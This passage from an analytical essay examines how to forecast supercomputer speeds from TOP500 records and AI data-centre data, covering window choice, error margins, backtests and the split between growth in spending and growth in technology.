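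Government laboratories, by contrast, have fairly stable budgets, so when a new machine didn't offer the improvement they were used to, they saved for another year or two and bought a bigger one. This kept the top of the list near its old trend until about 2013, when the laboratories could no longer lengthen the time between purchases. Feldman (2017), in *TOP500 Meanderings*, adds that electricity is also a limit. The largest power draw on the list had risen about ninefold in ten years, and a centre that has used all the power its building can supply must build a larger facility, wait for more efficient chips or rent computing elsewhere.

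The two kinds of buyer therefore widened the spread of performance on the list, which changed the slope of the trend in record-setting machines. Between 2008 and 2013, the performance of the top machines grew faster than the technology alone would explain. The extra growth depended on buyers saving up, which could not continue indefinitely.

### How the ranks have grown since 2014

This comparison uses speeds from the TOP500 lists of June 2014 and June 2026, twelve years apart. Each top-ten figure is the sum of the speeds of a list's ten leading entries.

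| Series | June 2014 (petaflop/s) | June 2026 (petaflop/s) | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No. 1 | 33.9 | 2,198 | 42% | 24 months | 32 times |
| Top ten combined | 112 | 9,860 | 45% | 22 months | 42 times |
| No. 10 | 3.14 | 435 | 51% | 20 months | 61 times |
| No. 100 | 0.390 | 21.9 | 40% | 25 months | 29 times |
| No. 500 | 0.134 | 2.66 | 28% | 33 months | 12 times |
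| Sum of all 500 | 274 | 18,730 | 42% | 24 months | 34 times |

No. 500's annual growth has roughly halved again, from 55% to 28%. The gap between the faster machines and No. 500 has also widened. Feitelson noted in 2005 that No. 100 had been about three times as fast as No. 500 since 1996. The ratio was still 2.9 in June 2014, but it had reached 8.2 by June 2026. Over the same twelve years, No. 1 went from being about 250 times as fast as No. 500 to about 830 times as fast.

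The widening gap between No. 1 and No. 500 accounts for 0.043 of the 0.151 OOM per year by which No. 1 has grown. If the gap stopped widening now and No. 500 kept growing at its present rate, a ten-year projection of the No. 1 trend would be 2.7 times too high. Nobody can be sure that the widening will stop, but the gap needs its own forecast, and extending the No. 1 trend assumes that it will keep widening.

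The speed of No. 10 grew faster than that of No. 1 because the comparison starts with an exceptional leader and ends with a more ordinary one. Tianhe-2 was 11 times as fast as No. 10 in June 2014, while LineShine is only five times as fast as the current No. 10. The comparison therefore understates growth at the top, and one that ended with an exceptional machine would overstate it. The combined speed of the top ten is less affected because no single machine supplies more than about 30% of the total.

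The total speed of all 500 machines is a less independent check than its name suggests, because the top ten supplied 41% of it in 2014 and 53% in 2026. The total rose from 14.99 to 18.73 exaflop/s in the six months to June 2026, and LineShine's arrival was equal to 59% of that increase. But the total still moves when the top speed is flat. According to 翁, it grew by 4.4% between June and November 2026, and the speed of No. 500 grew by 7.3%, while No. 1 did not change.

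Lower ranks are also less sensitive to a few missing machines. If Colossus belongs on the list, the top speed is wrong by a factor of more than three, while No. 500 just becomes No. 501. Many Chinese machines may be missing, since China had 76 systems on the list in June 2014 and only 18 in November 2026 (the later figure is from Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking*, 2026). But adding 188 unlisted machines near the top of the June 2026 list would raise the bottom speed by a factor of only 1.75, because the present No. 312, at 4.66 petaflop/s, would become the new No. 500.

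Commercial AI clusters are also missing from the TOP500. Scaled down, Eagle's result implies that about 70 of Nvidia's H100 chips would match the No. 500 machine. 翁 cites an estimate by Epoch AI that the world's installed AI computing power equals more than 15 million H100s. If their owners submitted every eligible cluster, they could probably fill the list many times over. The No. 500 machine is therefore far slower than the world's 500th fastest computer, and its slow growth partly reflects which owners still submit machines. Strohmaier and colleagues found that before 2012 about 190 of the 500 machines on each list were new. In November 2026, 27 were new.

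### When the top machine is the right choice

A forecast of how large a calculation a single project could run in ten years has to use the fastest machine, even though that series is noisy. Five hundred copies of the No. 500 machine would together have about 60% of LineShine's Linpack speed, but if they were spread across 500 buildings, they couldn't run one tightly connected simulation anywhere near that fast. Forecasts of what the best-funded government or company will be able to do before anyone else also need the fastest machine.

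There is some evidence that the No. 1 series tracks what single projects achieve. The Gordon Bell Prize goes each year to a scientific application with outstanding performance. Strohmaier and colleagues compared the speeds of the winning programs from 1993 to 2014 with the Linpack speeds of the November leaders. The winners' speeds grew by a factor of 1.85 a year and the leaders' by 1.89, and the winners averaged about half the leader's speed. These similar growth rates are better evidence than the 0.99 correlation between the two series, because any two quantities that grow this much over twenty years will correlate strongly. The match was poor in single years. In 2003, for example, the winner ran at only 14% of the Earth Simulator's Linpack speed.

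Lower ranks can also mislead a forecaster about the top, because different people buy those machines for different reasons. TOP500 suggested as early as 2014 that the market for the very largest systems might be behaving differently from the market for smaller ones. Suppose a forecaster in June 2014 had known exactly how fast one of the other series would grow over the next twelve years, and had applied that growth to Tianhe-2's speed. The No. 500 series would have given 0.67 exaflop/s for June 2026, less than a third of LineShine's 2.2. The No. 10 series would have given 4.7, the top ten combined 3.0, and the sum of all 500 about 2.3.

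The sum did best here, partly by luck and partly because the largest machines make up so much of it. For a forecast of No. 1, it seems reasonable to start from the speed of the top machine, apply the growth rate of the No. 1 series, and repeat with the growth rates of the top ten and the sum. With figures since 2014, these calculations give ten-year growth factors between 32 and 42. If the trend for No. 500 has recently diverged from the others, as it did in 2008, the forecaster should also calculate a forecast in which No. 1 follows it a few years later.

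## Choosing the time window and working out the error

In November 2001, a forecaster could have taken TOP500's speeds, drawn a line from ASCI Red's debut in June 1997, at 1.068 teraflop/s, to ASCI White's 7.226 teraflop/s, and extended it by five years. That line reaches 63 teraflop/s in November 2006. The Earth Simulator took first place in June 2002, and a line from the same starting point to its speed reaches 799 teraflop/s in November 2006. BlueGene/L led the November 2006 list at 280.6 teraflop/s, so the first forecast was 4.5 times too low and the second was 2.8 times too high.

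The two differ only in the window, the span of dates whose machines enter the calculation. Every forecaster has to choose one. The usual formulas for the resulting error are easy to apply but give margins that are much too narrow for record machines.

### The textbook margin of error

Suppose that n yearly points scatter around a straight line on the logarithmic scale, and that each misses the line by a random amount unrelated to the others. Call the typical miss s, in OOM. (To estimate s, add up the squared gaps between the points and the fitted line, divide by n − 2 and take the square root.) The uncertainty of the slope is then

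standard error of the slope = s / √S, where S = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

Here tᵢ is the date of each point and t̄ is the average date, so S is large when the dates are spread far apart. For n consecutive years, S equals n(n² − 1)/12, which is 10 for five points and 665 for twenty. With a scatter of 0.3 OOM, the standard error of the slope is 0.095 OOM per year for five points and 0.012 for twenty, so four times as much history makes the slope about eight times as precise.

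The margin on the forecast itself is wider. A prediction interval is the range in which a future value should fall with a stated probability, if the model is right:

forecast ± q × s × √(1 + 1/n + (t* − t̄)²/S)

The date of the forecast is t*, and q is a multiplier from Student's t distribution, which allows for s being an estimate. For a 95% interval, q is 3.18 with five points and 2.10 with twenty. Under the square root, the 1 accounts for the scatter of the future machine, 1/n for uncertainty in the line's height, and the last term for uncertainty in its slope. The last term grows as t* moves away from the middle of the window.

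For a forecast five years past the last of five yearly points, the square root in the error formula is √(1 + 0.2 + 4.9) = 2.47. Multiplying it by the residual standard deviation of 0.3 orders of magnitude (OOM) and the t-value of 3.18 gives an interval of ±2.36 OOM, or a factor of about 230 either way. A central forecast of 10 exaflop/s would then have a range of 0.04 to 2,300 exaflop/s. With twenty points, the square root is 1.17 and the interval shrinks to ±0.74 OOM, a factor of about 5.5.

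A scatter of 0.3 OOM is too high for supercomputers. Strohmaier and colleagues tabulate the speeds of the November leaders from 1993 to 2014 (in teraflop/s, although the column heading reads gigaflop/s), and the scatter of these 22 points around a line fitted to them is only 0.15 OOM. Halving the scatter reduces the intervals to a factor of 15 with five points and 2.3 with twenty. An error of a factor of 2.3 over five years would be very good, but it isn't realistic.

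### The pull of the last machine

The same algebra shows how strongly each machine affects the forecast. If one point moves up by 1 OOM while the others stay where they are, the forecast moves by

1/n + (tᵢ − t̄)(t* − t̄)/S

When a line is fitted to five yearly points, the last point has a weight of 0.2 + 2 × 7/10 = 1.6 in a forecast five years ahead. If the final machine is ten times faster than the trend would suggest, the forecast rises by 1.6 orders of magnitude, or 40-fold. The effect is more than tenfold because the last point both raises the line and makes it steeper. With twenty points, the same machine raises the forecast by only 0.26 orders of magnitude, or 1.8-fold.

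Few machines are ten times above trend, but the Earth Simulator was 2.8 times as fast as predicted by the trend line through the previous nine November leaders. An excess that large would multiply a five-year forecast by about five if it were in the last of five points, but would raise it by only 30% if it were in the last of twenty. This matters because people are probably most inclined to draw such a chart just after a new machine has taken first place, when the last point is more likely than usual to be above the trend.

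The first point also affects the forecast strongly, but in the opposite direction. With five points, its weight is −1.2, so a first machine twice as fast as the trend would cut the forecast by more than half.

### When errors add up

A leading machine may be fast because its builders found a cheaper way to connect processors. Later builders can copy them, so the gain lasts. The textbook formulas don't account for this, because they treat each machine's deviation from the trend line as temporary. They assume that if one year's leader is three times above trend, the next is as likely to be below the line as above it.

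A random walk with drift describes gains and losses that persist:

this year's log speed = last year's log speed + μ + a random shock

The drift μ is the average yearly gain, and the shocks have a standard deviation of K. To forecast h years ahead, start from the latest value and add h times the estimated drift. The natural estimate of the drift is the average of the past m yearly changes. Since every year's end is the next year's beginning, the values in between cancel, leaving

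estimated drift = (last value − first value) / m

If speeds follow a random walk, the standard way to estimate the trend is to join the two ends of the window rather than fit a line to all the points. The points in between affect only the estimate of K.

The forecast can go wrong in two ways. Future shocks accumulate, adding K² of variance for each year ahead. The estimated drift is also off by about K/√m, and this error is multiplied by h. Together they give

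error variance = K² × (h + h²/m)

That expression is exact only for a forecaster who knows K. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out what happens when K has to come from the same m changes. The expected squared error, in units of the estimated K², is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (h + h²/m)

With twenty changes, the extra factor is 1.12, which hardly matters. With four changes (five yearly points) it is 3, and with three changes (four yearly points) it is infinite. So a forecaster who has four yearly points and no outside knowledge of the noise cannot give a finite expected squared error.

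The two parts of the variance are equal when the horizon is as long as the window. A longer window shrinks only the h²/m part, so even an endless history would leave the uncertainty from future shocks. The h²/m part also shrinks slowly. Four times as many past changes halve the error in the drift, whereas with independent scatter, four times as many points cut the error in the slope to an eighth.

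For the November leaders from 1993 to 2014, K is 0.21 OOM. The table shows the 95% interval for a forecast five years ahead, as a factor above or below the forecast.

| Yearly points | Independent scatter of 0.3 OOM | Independent scatter of 0.15 OOM | Random walk with K of 0.21 OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 230 | 15 | 170 |
| 20 | 5.5 | 2.3 | 13 |
| No limit | 3.9 | 2.0 | 8 |

The last two columns describe the same machines, but with twenty points, a forecaster's choice between them changes the stated error from a factor of 2.3 to a factor of 13. Twenty points are too few to show on their own which column is right.

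### Evidence from other technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the random walk on the costs of many other products. They collected 66 cost histories, mostly from a Santa Fe Institute database, and kept the 53 with a statistically clear improvement. These include transistors, computer memory, polyester fibre, milk and Japanese beer, and more than half are chemicals.

They ran a backtest, which means making forecasts from the data available at a past date and comparing them with what happened. For each product and every possible starting year, they estimated the drift and the noise from the five latest changes, then forecast every later year up to twenty years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts. They divided each error by the noise estimated at the time so that errors for volatile and steady products could be compared.

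The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the simple random walk implies, seemingly because a good year for cost reductions was more likely to follow another good year. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the predicted distribution fitted well. Longer windows gave smaller errors, up to sixteen changes, the longest window they could test on a reasonable number of products. The method still worked on average even though several products had clear breaks in trend. Beyond about eleven years, progress tended to be somewhat slower than forecast, though few histories were long enough to test this.

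These results are encouraging for trend forecasts in general, but Farmer and Lafond dropped thirteen products because their full histories showed no clear improvement, which a forecaster at the time could not have known. They also studied costs, which can rise as well as fall, and their data included no series of record-setting computers.

One finding from the study of 53 products does carry over surprisingly well to the No. 1 series. Products that improved faster were also noisier, and a line through the data relates the two. At the No. 1 series' growth rate, that line gives a K of 0.21 OOM, the same as the measured value. The match could be luck, since it is only one comparison.

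Lunsford and West (2024) tested six forecasting models on long histories of ten macroeconomic variables. For variables that seem to wander without returning to a fixed level, the random walk gave reasonably accurate forecast intervals at 10 and 25 years, but no model did so at 50. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared simple time trends with Wright's law, which ties a product's cost to the total quantity made so far. In the great majority of cases, the two methods erred in the same direction and by similar amounts, so when a trend forecast was wrong, knowing production volumes did little to correct it.

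### Two forecasts from November 2014

A forecaster in November 2014 had data on 22 November leaders and could have used either model. The fitted line reaches 106 exaflop/s in November 2026, with a textbook 95% interval from 42 to 270. LineShine, which still leads, runs at 2.2 exaflop/s. The central forecast was therefore 48 times too high, and the error on the logarithmic scale was about four times the interval's margin.

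The random walk starts from Tianhe-2's actual speed and gives a forecast of 43 exaflop/s, with an interval from 0.5 to 3,800 exaflop/s. LineShine's speed is within that interval, but the top is about 7,600 times the bottom, so the speed was unlikely to fall outside it.

The right width for this series is probably somewhere in between. In Farmer and Lafond's data good years came in runs, but in the No. 1 series a big jump tends to precede a flat year, because a laboratory that has just taken first place seldom replaces its machine at once. Up to 2014 the correlation between one year's gain and the next year's was −0.37. Because unusually large and small gains partly cancel out, long-range forecasts are less uncertain. Farmer and Lafond's more general formula accounts for this correlation and narrows the interval to a factor of about 14 either way. The forecast was 20 times too high, so LineShine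 falls just outside that interval.

The forecast went wrong because growth slowed. The top speed gained 0.26 OOM per year before November 2014 and 0.15 afterwards. The slowdown is less certain than these rates suggest. If yearly shocks were independent, the gap between the rates would be only 1.5 standard errors, which chance could produce fairly easily. The negative correlation between shocks strengthens the case for a real slowdown, but the lower ranks provide better evidence because they also slowed and are much less noisy.

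### Old data after a break

If the trend did break, a long window mixes the old growth rate with the new one. Joining the ends of a window that contains both gives an average weighted by time, so

excess slope = (old slope − new slope) × old years / all years

From June 1993 to June 2013 the top speed grew by 0.288 OOM per year, and from June 2013 to June 2026 by 0.139. The slope over all 33 years is therefore 0.09 OOM per year above the recent one. If growth continues at the recent rate, a ten-year forecast from the full history will be about eight times too high.

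Under the random walk, with K known, dropping the oldest 20 years from a 33-year window raises the standard error of a ten-year forecast by only 17%, because most of the error comes from future shocks. So even a moderate suspicion that growth has changed is a good reason to shorten the window. But cutting it to three or four years makes the error much larger, because the h²/m term then dominates.

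It is hard to choose where the window should start. A window that starts with Tianhe-2's first list, in June 2013, and ends in June 2026 gives a doubling time of 26 months. Moving the start to its last list, in November 2015, gives 21 months. Both windows start and end at the same speeds, yet the later start doubles the projected ten-year growth, from 25-fold to 52-fold. A forecaster who tries several starting dates should report all the results, since it is easy to pick the one that looks best.

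### Counting plateaus as data

Plateaus are common in computer hardware. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, examined distributors' records for 1.74 million electronic components. For 29 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips, they tracked the frontier, meaning the level that the best 1% of products reached. They counted any gain of more than 0.10 orders of magnitude in a year as a substantial advance, and 78% of the episodes of advance lasted a single year. In three-year periods that began with an advance, the first year supplied 79% of the total gain on average. They also tried to predict advances in 204 capabilities. Adding data on competition and the mix of products didn't improve predictions based on the frontier's history alone.

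By their threshold, the November leaders advanced in long runs of consecutive years before 2014, including every year from 2007 to 2013. Since then, the only substantial advances have come in 2016, 2018, 2020, 2022 and 2024, each followed by a year with little or no change. LineShine is 1.2 times as fast as El Capitan, so it would not qualify as a substantial advance.

Counting each list on a plateau as an independent measurement makes the margin of error too small, even though a plateau does show that nobody has listed a faster machine. From Konyukhov and Moskovsky's twenty lists, the textbook formula gives a 95% range of 19 to 25 months for their doubling time of 22 months. But only five machines led those lists. A line through their five debuts has almost the same slope, with a range of 16 to 35 months. The other fifteen points add no new machines, yet they narrow the range to about a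 third of its width.

Using debuts alone also has a weakness, because it ignores the time since the latest record. A forecaster in late 2015 who plotted only debuts would have had the same chart as in June 2013, despite more than two years without a new record. It seems best to take the slope from evenly spaced dates, so that plateaus count, and to base the margin of error on the number of machines.

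### Backtesting the No. 1 series

Some windows give very inaccurate forecasts. The line from the CM-5 in June 1993 to Tianhe-2 in June 2013 covers twenty years and a 570,000-fold increase in speed. Extending it from Tianhe-2's speed gives 186 exaflop/s for June 2026, which is 85 times the 2.198 exaflop/s that TOP500 (2026) listed for LineShine that month.

Extending a line from Tianhe-1A in November 2010 through Tianhe-2, two and a half years later, gives a forecast of 5.0 exaflop/s for June 2018. Summit led the June 2018 list at 0.122 exaflop/s, so the forecast was about 40 times too high after only five years. The short window covered a period when five successive machines raised the top speed 13-fold. Its slope was too steep by 0.32 OOM per year, more than twice the error of the twenty-year window.

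These are extreme cases, so a fair test must also include the windows that gave accurate forecasts. The next table covers forecasts made each November from 2003 onwards whose outcomes are known, with 19 forecasts five years ahead and 14 forecasts ten years ahead. Speeds after 2014 come mainly from *Fastest supercomputer by year*, with TOP500's figures for 2025 and 2026. Each entry is the typical miss in either direction, calculated as the root mean square error in orders of magnitude and converted to a factor.

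| Method | Five years ahead | Ten years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Join the ends of the last 5 years, start from the current record | 2.8 times | 8.1 times |
| Join the ends of the last 10 years, start from the current record | 2.6 times | 7.8 times |
| Join November 1993 to the present, start from the current record | 2.5 times | 5.6 times |
| Fit a line to the last 10 years, start from the current record | 2.4 times | 7.3 times |
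| Fit a line to the last 10 years, start from the line | 2.5 times | 7.8 times |
| Assume no growth | 13 times | 120 times |

Extrapolating a trend through record machines is clearly more accurate than assuming no growth. Forecasts five years ahead were typically off by a factor of about two and a half, which is good enough for some kinds of planning. Forecasts ten years ahead were off by a factor of five to eight and tended to be too high. With ten-year windows joined end to end, every forecast for 2015 or later was too high.

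The length of the window made little difference to five-year forecasts. Doubling it from five years to ten reduced the typical error only from a factor of 2.8 to 2.6, which fits the random walk better than the textbook formula. For ten-year forecasts, using all the data since 1993 worked best because it diluted the unusually fast growth between 2004 and 2013. But using the full history did much worse near the end of the series: five-year forecasts made this way in November 2020 and 2021 were four and three times too high, while those from a line fitted to the previous ten years and started from the record at the time were 1.9 and 1.2 times too high.

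Small differences in the table mean little because the forecasts overlap heavily, and the 23 years they cover contain fewer than five separate five-year periods. The ten-year results depend largely on a single event, the slowdown after 2013. They would have been better without it, but a similar event could happen in the next ten years.

Strohmaier successfully forecast the first 100-teraflop/s and petaflop/s machines. The forecasts also appear in Strohmaier and Meuer (2003), in *Supercomputing*. They benefited from a horizon shorter than the ten-year window and from a steadier period, in which the top of the list kept to its trend until well after 2008.

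### Starting from the record or from the line

A forecast needs a starting level as well as a slope. Starting from the latest record carries that machine's whole deviation from the trend into the future, while starting from the fitted line removes it. The line is the better choice if deviations are temporary, and the record is better if they persist. Neither is clearly better in the table, where the typical misses at five years were factors of 2.4 and 2.5.

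Starting a forecast from the trend line can give impossible results for the next list or two. Konyukhov and Moskovsky's line, extended by one list to June 2023, gives 0.98 exaflop/s, but Frontier had already reached 1.10, and a record can't fall. Late in a plateau, the line can be too high instead. In November 2015, a line through the previous ten years of leaders stood at 64 petaflop/s, almost twice Tianhe-2's actual speed. A forecast starting there would have assumed that the next record-setting machine would close the whole gap. TaihuLight did more than that seven months later, at 93 petaflop/s, but the pace didn't last. The five-year forecast was 2.6 times too high when started from the line and 1.4 times too high when started from the record.

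A reasonable compromise is to start the forecast from the current record, then repeat it from the trend line. If the two forecasts differ by a factor of two, the error is at least that large, even if the formula gives a smaller one.

### Why published growth rates disagree

Published growth rates for the No. 1 series differ mostly because they cover different time windows, which is why Strohmaier and colleagues found a doubling time of 13 months and Konyukhov and Moskovsky found one of 22. The fitting method matters much less, since calculating the doubling time from only the first and last of the leaders that Strohmaier and colleagues used gives 14 months.

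*Green HPC* (Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues, 2024) reports an "average doubling time of 1.87 years" for Linpack performance, a figure Pilz and colleagues later cited. The accompanying chart starts in 1993 and shows both the top machine and the average of the list, but the paper doesn't specify which series the figure describes or how the researchers calculated it.

A doubling time of 1.87 years can't describe the top machine's growth over the whole period. Between June 1993 and November 2023 the top speed rose 20 million-fold, doubling every 15 months. Doubling every 1.87 years would have raised it only about 79,000-fold. The figure does match the later years. The doubling time is 1.81 years from Titan in November 2012 to Frontier in November 2023, and 2.03 years from Tianhe-2 in June 2013 to Frontier.

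The averaging method is another possible explanation. Suppose a quantity doubles every year for ten years and then every three years for another ten. The average of the two doubling times is two years, but the quantity doubles 13.3 times in those twenty years, or once every 18 months. Averaging doubling times gives slow periods too much weight, and on a plateau the doubling time is infinite. Averaging growth rates in OOM per year avoids the problem.

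*Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues, 2025) places the break in the second half of 2013 and finds that growth since then has followed Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The No. 1 series has grown at a similar rate, doubling every 26 months since June 2013. The figure of 1.87 years is therefore close to the recent rate, and calling it a long-run average misleads readers into thinking it reflects thirty years of evidence.

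A reader can check any published rate for this error in a minute by dividing the length of the stated period by the stated doubling time, raising 2 to that power, and comparing the result with the ratio of the last speed to the first. A fitted line may miss that ratio by a factor of two or three, but a factor of 250, as here, means that the rate belongs to a different series, period or kind of average.

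## Separating growth in spending from growth in technology

Frontier debuted at nine times Summit's speed, but Pilz and colleagues estimate that it also cost three times as much, about $600 million compared with $200 million in 2025 dollars. A dollar therefore bought three times as much speed as it had four years earlier, and the other factor of three came from a bigger budget. El Capitan also cost about $600 million and was only 1.6 times as fast as Frontier. The 44-month doubling time between those two machines is roughly what better technology delivered while the budget stayed level, although it looks like a slump on a chart of records.

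Extending a trend line through record speeds projects growth in spending and growth in technology together. The two have different causes and limits, so it helps to separate them before projecting either.

### Three ways to split a machine's speed

The same speed can be written as three different products:

speed = budget × speed per dollar

speed = number of chips × speed per chip

speed = electrical power × speed per watt

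Speed is the budget multiplied by speed per dollar, usually called price-performance. On a logarithmic scale, the slope of a speed trend is therefore the slope of the budget plus the slope of price-performance. Between the debuts of Summit and El Capitan, speed grew by 0.18 OOM per year, with 0.07 from larger budgets and 0.11 from better price-performance. Extending the full trend for ten years gives 63-fold growth, compared with 11-fold if budgets stay at $600 million. The split is approximate because the prices are rounded, but a modest error in them wouldn't eliminate the difference between the two forecasts.

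The money a government or company can raise limits the budget, factory output limits the number of chips, and the local grid limits the power. All three equations hold at once, so the computer can be no faster than the tightest of these limits allows.

### Bell's comparison at a fixed price

The computer designer Gordon Bell (1992) separated growth in spending from growth in technology in *Ultracomputers*, before the TOP500 existed. Until then, "supercomputer" had meant the most powerful general-purpose machine, which cost about $30 million. New designs linked thousands of cheap microprocessors, so a customer with more money could buy more of them. Bell called the resulting machines, which cost $50 million to $300 million each, ultracomputers.

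NEC's SX-3, the fastest computer at the time, had a peak of 22 gigaflop/s. Intel was offering a $300 million machine for late 1993 with a peak of 1.8 teraflop/s. A chart of peak speeds would show an 82-fold jump. If the SX-3 cost the usual $30 million, a factor of ten came from spending ten times as much and only a factor of eight from better technology. Bell doubted that most users would get even the eightfold gain, because machines with thousands of processors performed well only on very large problems and delivered "negligible performance" on the sizes that supercomputer users typically ran.

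Bell advised the US government to wait. The CM-5 provided 4,300 flop/s of peak speed per dollar in 1992, and Bell expected 25,000 by 1995, which would bring the price of a teraflop/s machine down to about $40 million. At that rate, a given speed becomes ten times cheaper in about four years, compared with nine and a half years at the rate between Summit and El Capitan. Waiting now lowers the price much more slowly than it did in 1992, which may be one reason why buyers who want a record spend more.

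Bell's forecast was fairly accurate. Bell (1996), in *Observations on Supercomputing Alternatives*, recalled predicting a $30 million teraflop/s computer for mid-1995 and now expected a teraflop/s machine in 1996. ASCI Red passed that speed on Linpack in time for the June 1997 list. Bell had also doubted that anyone could build a petaflop/s machine for half a billion dollars by 2001, and Roadrunner didn't reach a petaflop/s until 2008.

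Comparing machines at a fixed price shows how fast the technology is improving. Forecasting the largest machine also requires a separate estimate of its budget, since somebody may well pay more than that fixed price.

### What drove the growth of AI supercomputers

For AI, the fullest breakdown comes from Pilz and colleagues. They count a system as an AI supercomputer if it is on one campus, uses AI chips and is at least 1% as fast as the leading system at the time. To find these systems, they searched the web in successive 12-day windows from 2019 to early 2025, used a language model to extract machine names from the results, and checked the names by hand. They then added machines from the TOP500 and other lists. The resulting dataset has about 500 machines, which they estimate covers 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity.

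The regression uses the 57 machines that were among the world's ten fastest in 16-bit arithmetic when they first became operational, not just the record holders.

| Quantity | Growth per year | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Speed (16-bit) | 2.5 times | 2.4–2.7 |
| Number of chips | 1.6 times | 1.5–1.8 |
| Speed per chip | 1.6 times | 1.5–1.7 |
| Hardware cost, after inflation | 1.9 times | 1.8–2.1 |
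| Power | 2.0 times | 1.6–2.2 |
| Speed per watt | 1.34 times | 1.25–1.43 |

Dividing 2.5 by 1.9 gives growth in price-performance of about 1.3 times a year, so spending accounts for 70% of the slope. If hardware budgets stopped growing and nothing else changed, speed would double every two and a half years instead of every nine months. Over ten years, it would grow 16-fold instead of 9,500-fold.

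Part of the gain per chip may also be temporary. AI chips in general improved by a factor of 1.38 a year in 16-bit arithmetic, compared with 1.6 for the chips in the leading machines. The difference is probably because those machines mostly use the newest chips.

The narrow confidence intervals don't reflect how much the result depends on the starting date. Pilz and colleagues found several large systems from 2017 and 2018 that lay well above the later trend. They excluded these systems from the fit because their data before 2019 were too sparse to show whether these really were the largest systems until 2021 or whether the searches had missed others. They add that including the earlier systems would probably lower the growth rate for the number of chips.

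Summit is a good test because it came into use in 2018, outside the period of the fit. It had 27,648 chips, and Colossus had 200,000 in March 2025. If Summit is placed at the start of 2019, a line between the two machines gives growth in chips of 1.4 times a year rather than the fitted 1.6. The difference is larger for speed. Colossus was 57 times as fast as Summit, which is growth of 1.9 times a year, while the fitted rate over the same six years would have made it 285 times as fast. Over ten years, the fitted rate projects 13 times as much growth as the line between the two machines.

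More than half of that 57-fold rise, on a logarithmic scale, came in one step. In June 2024, the fastest machine in the dataset was Meta's, which was seven times as fast as Summit. Nine months later, Colossus was eight times as fast as Meta's machine.

Whether to include Summit depends on the forecaster's question. Pilz and colleagues point out that the early systems mostly served scientific research rather than large AI training runs, so a forecaster interested in training has some reason to exclude them. That reason doesn't apply if the forecaster wants to know how fast the largest machine of any kind has grown.

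### The projection for 2030 and the machines of late 2026

Pilz and colleagues then applied their growth rates to Colossus. They projected that a machine in June 2030 would have two million chips, need 9 gigawatts of power and run at 2 × 10²² FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. (Starting from Meta's machine nine months earlier would have given about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.) The 2030 machine's hardware would cost $200 billion, and buildings would add about $90 billion. They thought the chips and the money were attainable, and expected power to be the main obstacle.

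Growth in the first nineteen months was faster than the trend. SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, owns Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data centre. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates its computing power as equivalent to 1.475 million Nvidia H100 chips. Winer (2026), in *In ~30 days one single SpaceX data center will have more AI*, relays Epoch's estimate that it uses about 1,680 megawatts including cooling, based on imagery of 28 October. The table calculates its cost by multiplying that power by $29 billion per gigawatt, the typical figure from Epoch AI (2025). The trend columns apply the published growth rates to Colossus. The costs include $10 billion per gigawatt for buildings.

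| | Colossus, March 2025 | Trend for October 2026 | Colossus 2, October 2026 | Trend for June 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 200,000 | 0.9 million | 1.5 million | 20 million |
| Total power | 0.3 GW | 0.9 GW | 1.7 GW | 9 GW |
| Cost with buildings | $10 billion | $30 billion | $49 billion | $290 billion |

Colossus 2 is about 1.7 times as fast as the trend predicted, and it exceeds the trends in power and cost by similar factors. SpaceX beat the projection by building a bigger site, not by getting unexpectedly good chips. Colossus 2 has 7.4 times the computing power of the first Colossus and draws 5.6 times the electricity, so speed per watt improved only 1.3-fold.

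The cost is a rough estimate, but a second method gives nearly the same figure. *Musk and Colossus* (Heffernan, 2026) cites an Epoch model that put the cost of the whole Memphis campus at $48.7 billion in September, for 1.29 gigawatts of computing equipment. Scaling that cost to the 1.246 gigawatts that Colossus 2 now has gives $47 billion.

A bigger problem is that the two groups count different things. Epoch AI treats buildings within about 10 kilometres of each other as one data centre, even if no network connects them. Colossus 2 had three operating buildings in October, so 1.5 million is best treated as an upper limit on the size of a single machine there.

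The power estimates are also imprecise. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* says that about 80% of them should be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. On 6 November, the ranking still listed Colossus 2 second, with 946 megawatts of computing equipment, behind Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, with 1,037. The October imagery later raised the estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,246. A forecaster who downloaded the data in early November would have ended the trend line with Amazon's site instead of Colossus 2.

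Epoch AI found that the computing power of the largest data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024. This trend is based on nine record points from only five sites, in less than two years. Over ten years it would imply growth by a factor of 145,000, but Epoch's method note, *Largest AI Data Center*, extrapolates only to April 2028, about as far ahead as the data reach back.

### The argument that spending must soon slow

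The AI company OpenAI calculated that the computing used in the largest AI training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012. Since 2018, people have responded by arguing that growth driven by spending can't last.

*Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) estimated how long that rate could last. Computing was getting ten times cheaper only every 4 to 12 years, so most of the growth had to come from bigger budgets, and the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey took $10 million as the cost of the largest experiment so far, DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero. He assumed that a private company could spend at most $20 billion, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, and that the US government could spend at most $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, roughly the share the Manhattan Project had taken. If the trend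 continued, the cost would reach the company limit in about four years and the government limit in five or six. Specialised chips that made computing another thousand times cheaper would add only three or four years.

The calculation mistakenly treats the 0.97 years needed for tenfold growth as a yearly rate. Correcting this brings the deadlines forward by at most half a year.

Faster growth in computing power implies an earlier limit, and Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, concluded from the same data that it also implies lower returns. Suppose computing power is the main driver of AI progress, and observers had assumed that it doubled every two years when it really doubled every 3.4 months. The progress they saw then took seven doublings for every one they had counted, so each doubling contributed less than they thought. Garfinkel noted that people in other fields, such as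 drug development, treat rapidly rising research costs as a bad sign.

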